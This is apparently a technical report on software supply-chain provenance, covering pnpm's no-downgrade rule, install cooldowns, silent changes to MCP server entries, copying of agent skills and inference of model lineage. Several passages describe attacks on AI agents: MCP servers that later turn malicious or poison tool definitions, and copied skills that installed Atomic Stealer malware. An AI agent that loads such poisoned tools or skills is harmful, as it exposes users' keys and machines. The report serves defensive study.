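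Like LiteLLM, most attacked packages had no provenance or trusted publisher on any earlier release. Santos-Grueiro reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had hit. Only 289 of them, or 17.5%, had either kind of evidence on an earlier release. This figure is quite unstable because two large campaigns account for about half of the 289. Without those two it falls to 9.3%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing, but so will the number of harmless releases that the rule can block.

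Attackers could also have avoided detection fairly easily. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule:

- Thirteen belonged to packages that had only provenance before, which the attackers could have matched with provenance from a repository of their own.
- Two were the axios releases. The attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

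The remaining two were releases of ultralytics, a computer-vision library on PyPI. Few projects turn the rule on, so attackers have probably had little reason to add evidence so far. The 17 detections may therefore overstate how well the rule would work if it became common.

### uuid and axios side by side

uuid is a JavaScript library that generates unique identifiers. On 19 April 2026 its trusted publisher released version 14.0.0. Ten days later the project backported a security fix to three older lines. The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-41907* (2026) describes the flaw: some functions didn't check whether the memory that a program gave them was large enough, and could write incomplete data without an error. A maintainer published the first backport, 13.0.1, by hand. The trusted publisher then released 12.0.1 and 11.1.1 with the same fix. pnpm refuses only 13.0.1. On 4 May the project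 released the fix again through the trusted publisher as 13.0.2, which pnpm accepts.

On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the axios lead maintainer's account to publish 1.14.1 and then 0.30.4, a release on an older version line. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) compares npm's records for 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. GitHub Actions had published 1.14.0 as a trusted publisher, while 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account. The older line showed no such contrast because the project had set up trusted publishing only for 1.x and still used a long-lived token for 0.x, so the maintainers' own 0.30.3 had no provenance either.

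| Release | Published by | Provenance or trusted publisher | pnpm's rule | Separate history for each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uuid 13.0.1 | maintainer | none | blocks | allows |
| axios 0.30.3 | maintainers | none | blocks | allows |
| axios 0.30.4 | attacker | none | blocks | allows |
| axios 1.14.1 | attacker | none | blocks | blocks |

The rule cannot distinguish the honest releases from the malicious ones, because all four lack evidence that came with earlier releases of the same package. A reviewer can distinguish them better by looking at other evidence. For uuid, the trusted publisher released the same fix on two other release lines within minutes. For axios, Tafani-Dereeper found that the source code of 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which no axios code used and which installed the malware.

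aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, the documentation of another package manager with the same rule, recommends this kind of review. It advises users to compare the release's source, commit and notes with the last trusted release, and to look for new dependencies, install scripts and unexpected files. It also lists a cause unrelated to maintainers or attackers: a company's own copy of the registry may have dropped the provenance records.

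### Attempts to let backports through

Users and researchers have suggested several changes to the rule. The table shows how many of the failed installs would remain under each one, and how many of the 17 malicious releases the rule would still catch.

| Version of the rule | Popular installs that fail | Recently updated installs that fail | Malicious releases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 16 | 76 | 17 |
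| Separate history for each line | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| No check after 30 days | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Only the registered pipeline | 16 | 70–75 | 17 |
| Older lines declared manual | 2 | 37–43 | 14–15 |

The 30-day figures come from actual installs two days later, when 77 recently updated packages failed without a cutoff. The figures for the other alternatives come from replays. Their failure counts are minimums because pnpm reports only one blocked release per install, and it may block another once that one is resolved. The ranges depend on whether a release the rule refused still counts as part of the package's history.

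A pnpm user who couldn't install semver 6.3.1 asked pnpm to keep a separate history for each major version. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish under any major version. Separate histories would let most of the blocked backports through, but also axios 0.30.4 and two malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, a package of code-formatting settings. Attackers could then choose an older major version that has no provenance.

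pnpm added an age cutoff instead, which skips the check for releases older than a set limit. It works well in the replay because the popular packages' problems are old and the attacks were short. Every release that blocked a popular package was at least 629 days old, while registries removed the malicious releases within days. (The one that the cutoff misses has no known removal time.) But a cutoff doesn't help with new backports. pnpm would still have refused uuid 13.0.1 on the day it came out, and a malicious release that stays undetected past the limit goes unchecked.

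With declared pipelines, a maintainer would tell the registry which workflows may publish the package, and the registry would refuse all other uploads. There would be no need to guess the project's habits, and an attacker could not use provenance from a different repository. However, the project would have to send every backport through its workflow, as uuid did with 13.0.2. In the replay, the registry refuses 31 to 33 of the 34 releases that caused failed installs under this policy.

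A project could also declare that it publishes certain older release lines by hand. This has much the same benefits and drawbacks as separate histories, but the project makes the choice openly and can later reverse it. An attacker with the maintainer's account could edit the declaration, so Santos-Grueiro suggests delaying such edits and recording them in a public log. The web standard HPKP is a discouraging precedent. It let websites declare which keys browsers should accept, but a site that changed its keys could lock out its visitors, and Chrome eventually removed the feature.

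Finer ranks have not helped much so far. In pnpm 11, a trusted publisher counts only if the release also has provenance, and releases that a maintainer has approved with a second login factor get a new top rank. With these ranks, five of the recently updated packages that had failed could be installed, but seven others began to fail. Five of those seven failed because a single earlier release had the extra approval and later ones did not. The latest versions of pnpm can sometimes install an older version of a package that passes the check. This keeps the project working, but the older version may lack the fix in the blocked one.

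In practice people rely on exemptions, which Kochan's *pnpm 10.22* introduced soon after the rule. Santos-Grueiro found that 994 repositories exempt exactly semver 6.3.1, which is fairly safe because it allows only one known release. Another 290 exempt whole packages, which would also let through any malicious version released later.

aube has a built-in list of 12 such packages, under the heading "Wall of shame". The list includes semver and eslint-config-prettier. Attackers published four malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier in 2025. pnpm's rule flags all four, but aube's default settings would skip the check. The same documentation advises users to exempt single versions where possible and warns that an exemption doesn't prove a package safe.

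### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, which tool makers often call a cooldown, requires no evidence of origin. The installer ignores any version released less than, say, a day ago, which leaves time for someone to find malware in it. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait keeps out 36 of them, more than twice as many as the no-downgrade rule flags. A seven-day wait keeps out 40.

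The rule still adds to the protection of a one-day wait, because it flags all five releases that the wait doesn't keep out. Four of them are the eslint-config-prettier versions, so aube's built-in exemption removes most of this extra protection.

The axios attack shows that even a short wait before installing a new release can be enough to avoid a malicious one. According to the lead maintainer's timeline, quoted in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), the first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC, and outsiders had noticed by about 01:00. The attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports, but another maintainer contacted npm, which removed both malicious versions at 03:15. Automatic builds had already downloaded them. OpenAI used one of these builds in signing its Mac applications and had to replace its signing certificates. OpenAI's explanation included the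 lack of a waiting period, according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026).

Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites a similar result from security engineer William Woodruff, who found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week. But people may discover well-known attacks on popular packages faster than other attacks. Among the 4,229 malicious npm versions in the advisory count, 76% had an advisory within one day and 83% within seven. Registries often remove malware before an advisory comes out, so the true protection is probably better than these figures suggest. There is no comparable evidence yet for agent skills, which fewer companies monitor.

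Waiting periods for new releases have spread quickly. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives one day as the default, although Santos-Grueiro notes that this default still allows a newer version when no older one fits. The wait is strict only if users set the period themselves. npm added an optional wait in February 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, now waits three days by default, and Snyk's update tool waits 21 days.

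Before defaults like these, most projects didn't set a waiting period for updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Only 135 adopted its waiting period in the ten months after GitHub introduced it. Seven days was the most common choice, and very few projects set different periods for major and minor updates.

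A waiting period also delays security fixes, so Dependabot lets security updates skip it. A wait can also conflict with pnpm's rule, which doesn't check releases older than a set cutoff. Of 588 repositories that combine the rule with a waiting period and an age cutoff, 157 set a cutoff no longer than the wait. In those repositories, a release that is old enough to install is already too old for the rule to check, so the rule applies only to packages that are exempt from the wait.

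The recorded date can also make a release look older than it is. Nesbitt points out that Dependabot dates a GitHub Actions release by its commit. If a maintainer committed the code 100 days ago and released it yesterday, the release passes a seven-day waiting period immediately. Marketplaces that download agent skills from GitHub would have to solve the same problem.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) also reports a moral objection to waiting. The programmer Cal Paterson argued that people who wait free-ride on those who don't, since somebody else has to get hacked first. Woodruff replied that security companies do most of the detection, and they have a financial incentive to find malware quickly whether or not anyone has installed it. The axios timeline fits his view reasonably well, as staff from one such company were among the first to report the attack.

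Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release before distributing it. Scanners could inspect the release during that time, and a notice to all maintainers might reveal a theft before anyone was harmed. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but doubted that registries could take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. A queue would also need an exception for urgent fixes, and an attacker might try to use that exception.

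### MCP servers that change under the same name

Waiting periods and the no-downgrade rule work only when a user installs a particular version, so they can't help with MCP servers that run on their operators' machines. But the public MCP registry keeps the old versions of each server's entry, and Kraishan used them to measure how often servers change while keeping their names.

By August 2026 the registry held 72,606 version records, and 8,900 servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions, checking the server's description, the packages it lists for users to install and the remote addresses it lists for them to connect to. Kraishan counted a change as silent if the identifiers stayed the same but their meaning or destination changed. Examples are a rewritten description and a remote address that moves to a different host (the machine or domain that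 answers requests).

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change | 51.1% |
| Any silent change | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Most of the figure for silent changes comes from rewritten descriptions, many of which presumably just improve the wording or mention a new feature, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Among the servers that changed at all, half did so within a day of their first release. An alert for every change would soon overwhelm a reviewer.

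A move to a different host is more serious and rarer, affecting 370 servers. The server keeps its name, but the user's requests, perhaps including access keys, go to another machine, and the protocol doesn't notify anyone. A rug pull, in which a server gains users' trust and then becomes malicious, would look the same. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but the registry's records don't show whether a move was a migration or a takeover. There were 441 moves in about eleven months, roughly 40 a month, so the registry could probably have a person check each one.

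Silent change is also associated with security problems. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available source code, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. At that ratio, if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of those with silent changes would. Most high-severity findings in the census concern servers that accept connections without a login, which suggests carelessness more than malice. Kraishan attributes the association to less mature projects, which both change their entries more and make more mistakes. A reviewer could therefore use silent change to decide which servers to inspect first, but it is poor evidence that a server is hostile.

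The registry's records also omit the definitions of a server's tools, the part that matters most to an agent, so an operator can introduce tool poisoning later without changing the registry entry. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of these definitions, publish machine-readable differences between versions, and require users' consent when a server moves to a new host.

Until then, the programs that connect agents to servers could pin each server's host and the fingerprints of its packages. They could also save the tool descriptions they receive and compare them with those sent at the next connection. Neither check would detect an operator who keeps the same host and descriptions but replaces the code behind them.

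## How agent skills are copied and changed

Most agent skills have no series of releases to compare, because developers share them by copying folders from one GitHub repository to another. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, and 50.5% of them were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. A scanner that flags one skill may therefore flag dozens more with the same text. A reviewer who knows that those skills are copies can read the text once, as long as the copies haven't changed since.

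### Copies, forks, clones and derivation

Four terms describe how two skills can relate, and each needs different evidence:

- A copy has exactly the same bytes as another file. A program can check this by comparing the files' fingerprints.
- A fork is a copy of a whole repository that a developer makes through GitHub, which records the parent.
- A clone is a skill that resembles another one closely enough for a detector to link them.
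- Derivation means that somebody made one skill from another. Only history can show this, such as a fork record, dated commits or an acknowledgement in the text.

Similarity between two skills doesn't show which was copied from the other, or whether either was. Both may come from a third skill or a common template, or two people may have written much the same thing independently. Even identical files can arise without copying. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 apparent cases of copying between open-source projects and classified 28.9% as coincidental or machine-generated. For example, many tools write the same default file into every new project.

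Dates help identify the original skill, but the oldest known copy need not be the original, which may be private, deleted or missing from the collection. Destefanis and colleagues store the details of one copy from each group of identical copies and don't assume that it came first. They also note that two identical SKILL.md files can have different scripts beside them, so a matching SKILL.md doesn't prove that the whole skill matches.

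### Finding clones across text and code

Fingerprints miss any copy with even one changed character. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a detector called SkillReuse to find such copies. Ordinary clone detectors compare program code, but a SKILL.md file mixes metadata, prose and code, and an adapter may rewrite one part and leave the others alone. SkillReuse works as follows:

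1. Split each file into its metadata (such as name and description), its prose and its code.
2. Turn each part into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and measure how similar the two skills' lists are on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Compare the two whole files as plain text in the same way, and compare their layout, such as the number of code blocks.
4. Combine the results into a probability that the two skills are clones.

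The last step uses logistic regression:

P(clone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b* + *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*m* + *w*₃*p* + *w*₄*c* + *w*₅*mp* + *w*₆*pc* + *w*₇*mc* + *w*₈*l*

Here *t* is the similarity of the whole text, *m* of the metadata, *p* of the prose, *c* of the code and *l* of the layout. The model learns *b* and the weights *w* from labelled pairs. The products let the model treat a match in two parts as stronger evidence than a match in either part alone.

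One skill for finding a common web security flaw contained 26 blocks of code. A second author moved the material into 24 linked files and left no code in SKILL.md, but kept the original author's name in the metadata. The two versions have a metadata similarity of about 0.95, a prose similarity of about 0.60 and a code similarity of 0, so a detector that compares only code would miss the connection.

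The researchers tested SkillReuse on 300 pairs of skills. Half were clones, of which 75 came from GitHub forks with a known parent and 75 were made by altering real skills. The other 150 pairs were unrelated, but 100 of them shared a subject and much of its vocabulary. The table shows the percentage of clones that each of three methods found.

| Kind of clone | Pairs | SkillReuse | Plain word comparison | MinHash |
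|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names or labels changed | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parts added, removed or edited | 50 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Same purpose, largely rewritten | 57 | 81 | 67 | 19 |

MinHash, a fast method that compares short runs of characters, works for light edits but misses most rewrites. Overall, SkillReuse found 92.7% of the clones, and 95.2% of the pairs it flagged were real clones. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.939 but fell to 0.886 on a larger test of 450 pairs.

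They then ran the detector on 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace, using a stricter threshold. It linked 66.8% of the skills to at least one other, in 1.06 million pairs, although only 14.6% were exact duplicates. These totals are much less certain than the benchmark results. The detector scored about five billion pairs, so wrongly linking just one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false links. The benchmark had 150 unrelated pairs, too few to detect such a low error rate. The largest cluster is another reason for caution, because its 61,651 skills, 45% of the total, can hardly all descend from one skill. They are joined by chains in which A resembles B and B resembles C.

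Zhu and colleagues treat a clone link as a reason to look at a skill, and their security test supports this. They searched for code associated with known weaknesses, such as commands that give an outsider remote control, and found it in 938 skills, some of which were openly meant for security testing. Clone links connected the 938 skills to 6,376 related skills, but only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same suspicious code.

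The researchers also confirmed that 22 skills installed the Atomic Stealer malware as part of ClawHavoc, a January 2026 campaign against OpenClaw users. These skills had close relatives, with scores of 0.94 to 0.96, that contained the same legitimate instructions. Only three of the links led to a skill that also contained the malware. A registry that blocked everything similar to a malicious skill would mostly have removed harmless skills, perhaps including the ones the attackers had copied.

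### Rebuilding the history of copying

To find out who copied from whom, Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the commit history of the skills in the GitSkills collection. The result is a dated network of 2,193,119 adoptions, where an adoption means that a repository acquired a skill. Seddik reconstructed it in these steps:

1. Keep files named exactly SKILL.md that have valid metadata and first appeared on or after 1 October 2025. Leave out GitHub forks. Treat each distinct text as one skill.
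2. Date each adoption by the first commit that contains the skill. If that commit is older than the repository itself, use the repository's creation date, because mirrors bring old history with them.
3. Join the versions of a skill that edits connect into a lineage. The first adoption in the lineage is its origin.
4. Look for commits that add ten or more SKILL.md files. If a single repository already held at least half of the existing lineages in such a commit, count the commit as a copy event and that repository as its source.
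5. Record a transmission for each lineage in the copy event that the source held first. Count all other adoptions as individual ones, with no known source.

Suppose a commit adds twelve skills, and ten of them belong to lineages that already exist elsewhere. Before the commit, repository A held seven of the ten and repository B held four. A passes the threshold of five, so it counts as the source, and the network gains seven links from A even if the developer copied one of those seven skills from B.

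In the network, developers copy entire catalogs (repositories that collect other people's skills) far more often than single skills, and a few repositories are the source of almost all copies. Most adoptions lead to no further copying, and 64.2% of repositories share no skill with any other. But one skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories through up to 12 generations of copies.

Seddik checked the method against 1,534 skill folders in which an installation tool had recorded where and when it got the skill. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source held the skill earlier in 99.1%. However, the rule's choice of source matched the recorded one in only 26.7% of cases. The rule selects the repository that held most of the batch, usually a catalog, even when the skill came from somewhere else.

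The dates are therefore reliable, but the individual links are weak evidence of who copied from whom. Seddik concludes that the network describes distribution and doesn't identify authors. A reviewer who wants to find a skill's author should treat the named source as a starting point.

He and colleagues chose sources for ordinary code files by scoring each candidate project on its age, popularity and activity, on whether its owner's name resembled the author's, and on whether it was a known original. One of the researchers checked 502 of the results by hand and judged 89.5% correct. Most errors came from originals missing from the data, unreliable popularity figures or wrong dates. The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because one relies on a person's judgement and the other on installation records. Still, the difference suggests that evidence about each project could improve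 the choice of source for skills.

### Fixes rarely reach the copies

When a skill's author corrects a mistake, the copies usually stay as they are. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. This figure corrects for an error in studies that look at a single date, which understate the share by a factor of 3.3 because an updated copy looks the same as a fresh copy of the new version.

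Seddik also followed groups of repositories that held identical copies of a skill. When any copy in a group changed, all the repositories moved to the same new version only 11.1% of the time. Such shared updates were much more common when one owner controlled the whole group.

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Lulla and colleagues (2026) matched 2,462 skills in ordinary projects to similar ones on Skills.sh by name and text. They assumed that the Skills.sh version came first. Three quarters of the project copies were nearly word-for-word matches. Of the 1,295 copies that their owners never updated, 40.2% had missed at least one later change to the Skills.sh version. When both versions had changed, the local copy diverged from the Skills.sh version in 62.3% of cases.

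Missing an edit is often harmless, since most edits have nothing to do with security. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, classified about half of all changes to actively maintained skills as improvements to something that already worked. Seddik's 20.9% is therefore hard to compare with the 47–84% of vulnerable code copies that received a fix in the study by He and colleagues, because Seddik's figure covers edits of every kind and theirs covers only security fixes. The upper end of their range counts any edit that replaced the vulnerable file.

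A fix at the source also needs checking. Huang and colleagues examined 876 commits meant to make a skill more secure, and ran two scanners on the skill before and after each commit.

| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | No change | More serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

This doesn't prove that most of the fixes failed, because the scanners may have missed the original problem, or the fix may have added a warning that a scanner can't interpret. But a reviewer shouldn't close a finding just because a commit message mentions security.

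Copies miss fixes largely because few are linked to their source. In the study by He and colleagues, only 4.3% of copying cases recorded where the file came from, and 2.0% recorded the version. Gao and colleagues report that some people who adapt skills delete the licence and the author's name.

In April, GitHub (2026) introduced a partial remedy, an installation tool called gh skill. It writes the source repository, the version and an identifier for the folder's contents into the SKILL.md file, so the information stays with the file when somebody copies it again. To check for updates, a second command compares the stored identifier with the current one at the source (GitHub, *gh skill update*). If a skill has no such record, the command asks the user where it came from.

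The tool makes updates easier, but somebody still has to run it, and it skips skills that a user has fixed at one version. A reviewer also can't use it to prove that a copy is unchanged. The command compares the stored identifier rather than the files on the user's computer, so a skill with local edits can still count as up to date. The record is also ordinary text that anyone can alter.

### What modified copies gain

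Changed copies deserve more attention than exact ones, especially if they can run commands that the earlier version couldn't. Seddik found that modified copies gain this ability more often than they lose it. Edits written by the new owners add and remove abilities about equally often. Most of the gain comes from replacing the copy with a version of the same skill that already exists elsewhere, so reviewers can read that version once and recognise it wherever it turns up.

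In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 sets of edits in forks of six popular skill repositories. They searched the added lines for sensitive patterns, such as references to passwords or outside servers, and found at least one in 18.6% of the sets. About 73% of the matches were in written instructions or documentation and only 18% in scripts, so a review that covers only code would miss most of them.

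The 18.6% probably overstates how often an edit adds a new danger. The patterns were designed for code, so they can match a sentence that merely mentions a password. When Seddik compared such edits with the exact version the owner had copied, most of the sensitive lines replaced something of the same kind. The sample is also skewed, because 61.6% of it came from forks of one repository.

Commit messages are a poor substitute for reading the changes. Wu and colleagues inferred the types of change from the messages alone and compared them with the actual edits. On average, the messages covered 63.4% of the types of change in a set of edits, and 59.8% of the types inferred from the messages were absent from the edits.

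### Which repositories to review first

Because a few repositories supply most copies, checking those first could stop risky skills before they spread. Seddik tested this with a model of how developers choose a source. Each repository *j* gets a score *s*ⱼ, a weighted sum of the logarithms of its age, its stars, the number of skills it holds and the number of times others have copied from it. The probability that it becomes the source of the next copy event is

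P(*j*) = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ)

where the sum covers all repositories that could have been the source. Past copying matters a great deal. For batches of fewer than 100 skills its weight is 1.64, so if the logarithms are natural ones, doubling a repository's past copies roughly triples its odds of being chosen.

Seddik fitted the model to data from before 1 April 2026, ranked the repositories by score and tested the ranking on later data. In the test, reviewing a repository removes all its high-risk skills and every later copy descended from them. Reviewing the 100 top-ranked repositories would have stopped 14.9% of high-risk adoptions after the cutoff, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. The model's ranking also did better than ranking by stars when Seddik moved the cutoff to 1 March or 1 May.

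A registry might not need the full model. A count of past copies identified four times as many later transmissions as stars did, and the number of skills in a repository worked about as well. Seddik recommends ranking by past copies. A registry also has time to act, because a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week.

The 14.9% needs some qualification:

- "High-risk" refers to what a skill can do, such as run bundled programs or use tools without asking. Most of the prevented adoptions may have been harmless.
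- The test uses the same network that credits catalogs too often. If a developer actually got a skill from its author, cleaning up the catalog wouldn't have stopped that copy. The true benefit may therefore be smaller.
- Even a ranking chosen with hindsight would prevent only about a quarter of the adoptions, since roughly half involve skills that didn't exist at the time of the review.

That is still a good result for reviewing 100 of more than 250,000 repositories. Most of the top sources without stars are ordinary projects that a reviewer would otherwise have little reason to pick.

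### One flagged skill with 40 copies

An invented example shows how lineage can save work. A scanner flags a skill that turns meeting notes into a PDF, because its script runs a shell command. The reviewer reads the skill, sees that the command only starts a document converter, and decides the finding is a false positive. The skill has 40 copies in other repositories, and the reviewer sorts these copies by comparing every file in each folder.

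| Copies | Difference from the flagged skill | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | None, in any file | Reuse the verdict |
| 5 | Only the lines that gh skill adds | Remove those lines, compare again and reuse the verdict |
| 6 | All match one later version from the source | Read that version once |
| 4 | Same SKILL.md but a different script | Read each script |
| 3 | The owner edited the instructions | Read the changed lines in context |

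The reviewer settles 27 copies without further reading and needs eight more readings for the other 13. Including the first reading, that makes nine, compared with 41 for a review without lineage.

ClawHub reuses VirusTotal's verdict when a skill's fingerprint is known. But according to OpenClaw, the registry computes the fingerprint from a package that includes information about the publisher, so the same skill gets a different fingerprint when somebody else publishes it. To recognise copies across publishers, a registry would need a second fingerprint that covers only the skill's own files.

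Identical bytes justify the same verdict on the text, but some things outside the text still need a check:

- **Links.** Linked pages can change later, so one check covers every copy with that address, but only for that day. An edited copy with a new address needs its own check.
- **Files outside the folder.** An instruction to run a script elsewhere in the repository can lead to a different script in each of the 40 repositories.
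- **The owner.** Each new owner can change their copy at any time, and some attackers have done so after gaining users. The reviewer should store the fingerprint and look again when it changes.
- **The agent.** Seddik found that skills installed for other agents often name tools that only Claude Code provides, so the same instructions may work differently there.

If the reviewer had found malware instead, the 27 matching copies would contain it too, and the reviewer would have to search each of the other 13 for the harmful part. At Seddik's average rate, removing it at the source would correct only about eight of the 40 copies, so the reviewer would have to contact the other owners or ask GitHub to act.

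## How models descend from other models

Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most modify weights that somebody else has published, so a popular model can have hundreds of descendants. File fingerprints rarely help identify a model's parent, because even brief training can change nearly every number in the file. A reviewer has to rely on what the uploader wrote or infer the parent from the model itself.

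### Ways to make one model from another

- **Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on new examples, starting from its existing weights. Some fine-tuning produces only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs together with the parent's unchanged ones.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- **Quantization** stores the weights with less precision, so that the model takes up less memory.
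- **Distillation** trains a new model to imitate another one's outputs. The new model picks up behaviour from its teacher but none of its weights.

These steps often follow one another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized, and only two of the 18 have children of their own.

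### Declared parents

On Hugging Face, the uploader identifies a model's parent by entering text in the base_model field of the model card, the page that describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field can name one parent or, for a merge, several. The platform infers only the type of relationship, such as adapter or quantized version, and the uploader can also set that by hand.

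A declared parent is one that the model's uploader has named, while an inferred parent is one that somebody has worked out from the model's behaviour or weights. The family trees by Laufer and colleagues use only declared parents. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that declaring a parent is optional and that no mechanism checks the declaration. It can be wrong without any bad intent, for instance when a third party re-uploads a model and leaves the parent field empty.

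Even an honest declaration may not identify a model's parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) encountered parents declared as a generic name, such as bert-base-uncased, or as a folder on the uploader's own computer. For merged models, it kept only the parent with the most downloads, which simplifies the tree but omits the rest of the ancestry. Someone else can also take over a parent's name after the child's uploader has recorded it.

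Estimates of how many models have a card conflict. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. The two may have counted different models or defined a card differently. A model with a card may still be poorly documented, since the shortest card Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long.

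A parent's card is also a poor guide to a model derived from it. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data of related models and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. In later generations, cards get shorter and licences become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms.

### Testing whether two models agree too often

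Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, infer parentage from a model's answers alone. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a child should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. To test whether model *g* descends from model *f*, they proceed as follows:

1. Collect *T* unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
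2. Ask both models for the next token (a word or part of a word). The agreement *μ* is the share of sentences on which they give the same one.
3. Measure *g*'s agreement *μ*ᵢ with each of *m* control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of *g*.
4. For each control, use a *z*-test to compute a *p*-value, the probability of a lead at least as large as *f*'s if *f* were really no closer to *g* than the control is.
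5. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The *k*-th must be no greater than 0.05 / (*m* − *k* + 1). If all of them pass, conclude that *g* descends from *f*.

The last step is the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It keeps the risk of a chance result at 5% however many controls there are. The usual *z*-test for two proportions is

*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ) / √(2*q*(1 − *q*) / *T*)

where *q* is the average of *μ* and *μ*ᵢ. Suppose *f* and *g* agree on 52% of 1,000 sentences, and the closest control agrees with *g* on 49%. Then *z* is 1.34 and *p* is about 0.09, so the test finds no descent. With 3,000 sentences and the same percentages, *p* falls to 0.01 and the test can succeed.

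When nobody suspects a particular parent, a second version of the test picks the model closest to *g* from all candidates and controls. If that model is a candidate rather than a control, the test checks whether it is significantly closer to *g* than all the others. The researchers tried this version on two sets of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 pretrained models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, and 100 fine-tuned children. The other had 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 children and 148 models with no known relatives. Precision here is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true children whose parent the test found.

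| Sentences | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 sentences, recall reached 89% and 82%. Adding sentences also reduces precision, because the test starts detecting small similarities unrelated to descent. Choosing sentences on which the known models disagree gave similar accuracy with only 500 sentences.

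The errors have several causes:

- **Similar training.** GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large give the same next token 64% of the time, against an average of 33% for pairs of small pretrained models, although neither descends from the other.
- **Poor controls.** With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. A control that itself descends from *f* has the opposite effect and can hide a real link.
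- **Heavy fine-tuning.** A child that has changed a great deal may no longer resemble its parent. The true parent was the closest model in 93% of cases in the first set and 89% in the second.

The researchers didn't test cases where developers deliberately disguise a model's origin. Some of the answers they treated as correct may also be wrong, because they had to take them partly from declared parents and, for the smaller models, also from names, descriptions and similar weights.

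When the reviewer already suspects a particular parent, precision is close to 100%. But that test used equal numbers of true and false pairs, so precision would be lower in a search of a whole registry, where true children are rare.

### Finding out which model came first

Agreement is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. Ogawa and colleagues recover the direction from log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and later descendants should keep most of the increase. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, works as follows:

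1. For each task that somebody may have used for fine-tuning, collect example questions and answers.
2. Compute each model's average log-likelihood per token on the answers.
3. For each ordered pair of models *f* and *m*, subtract *f*'s average from *m*'s. The result, *δ*, shows how much better *m* fits the task.
4. Score how well *f* would fit as the parent of *m*: *s*(*f* → *m*) = *δ*₁ − max(*δ*₂, |*δ*ₘᵢₙ|), where *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the largest and second-largest differences across tasks and *δ*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest.
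5. Find the tree that starts at the original model and has the highest total score.

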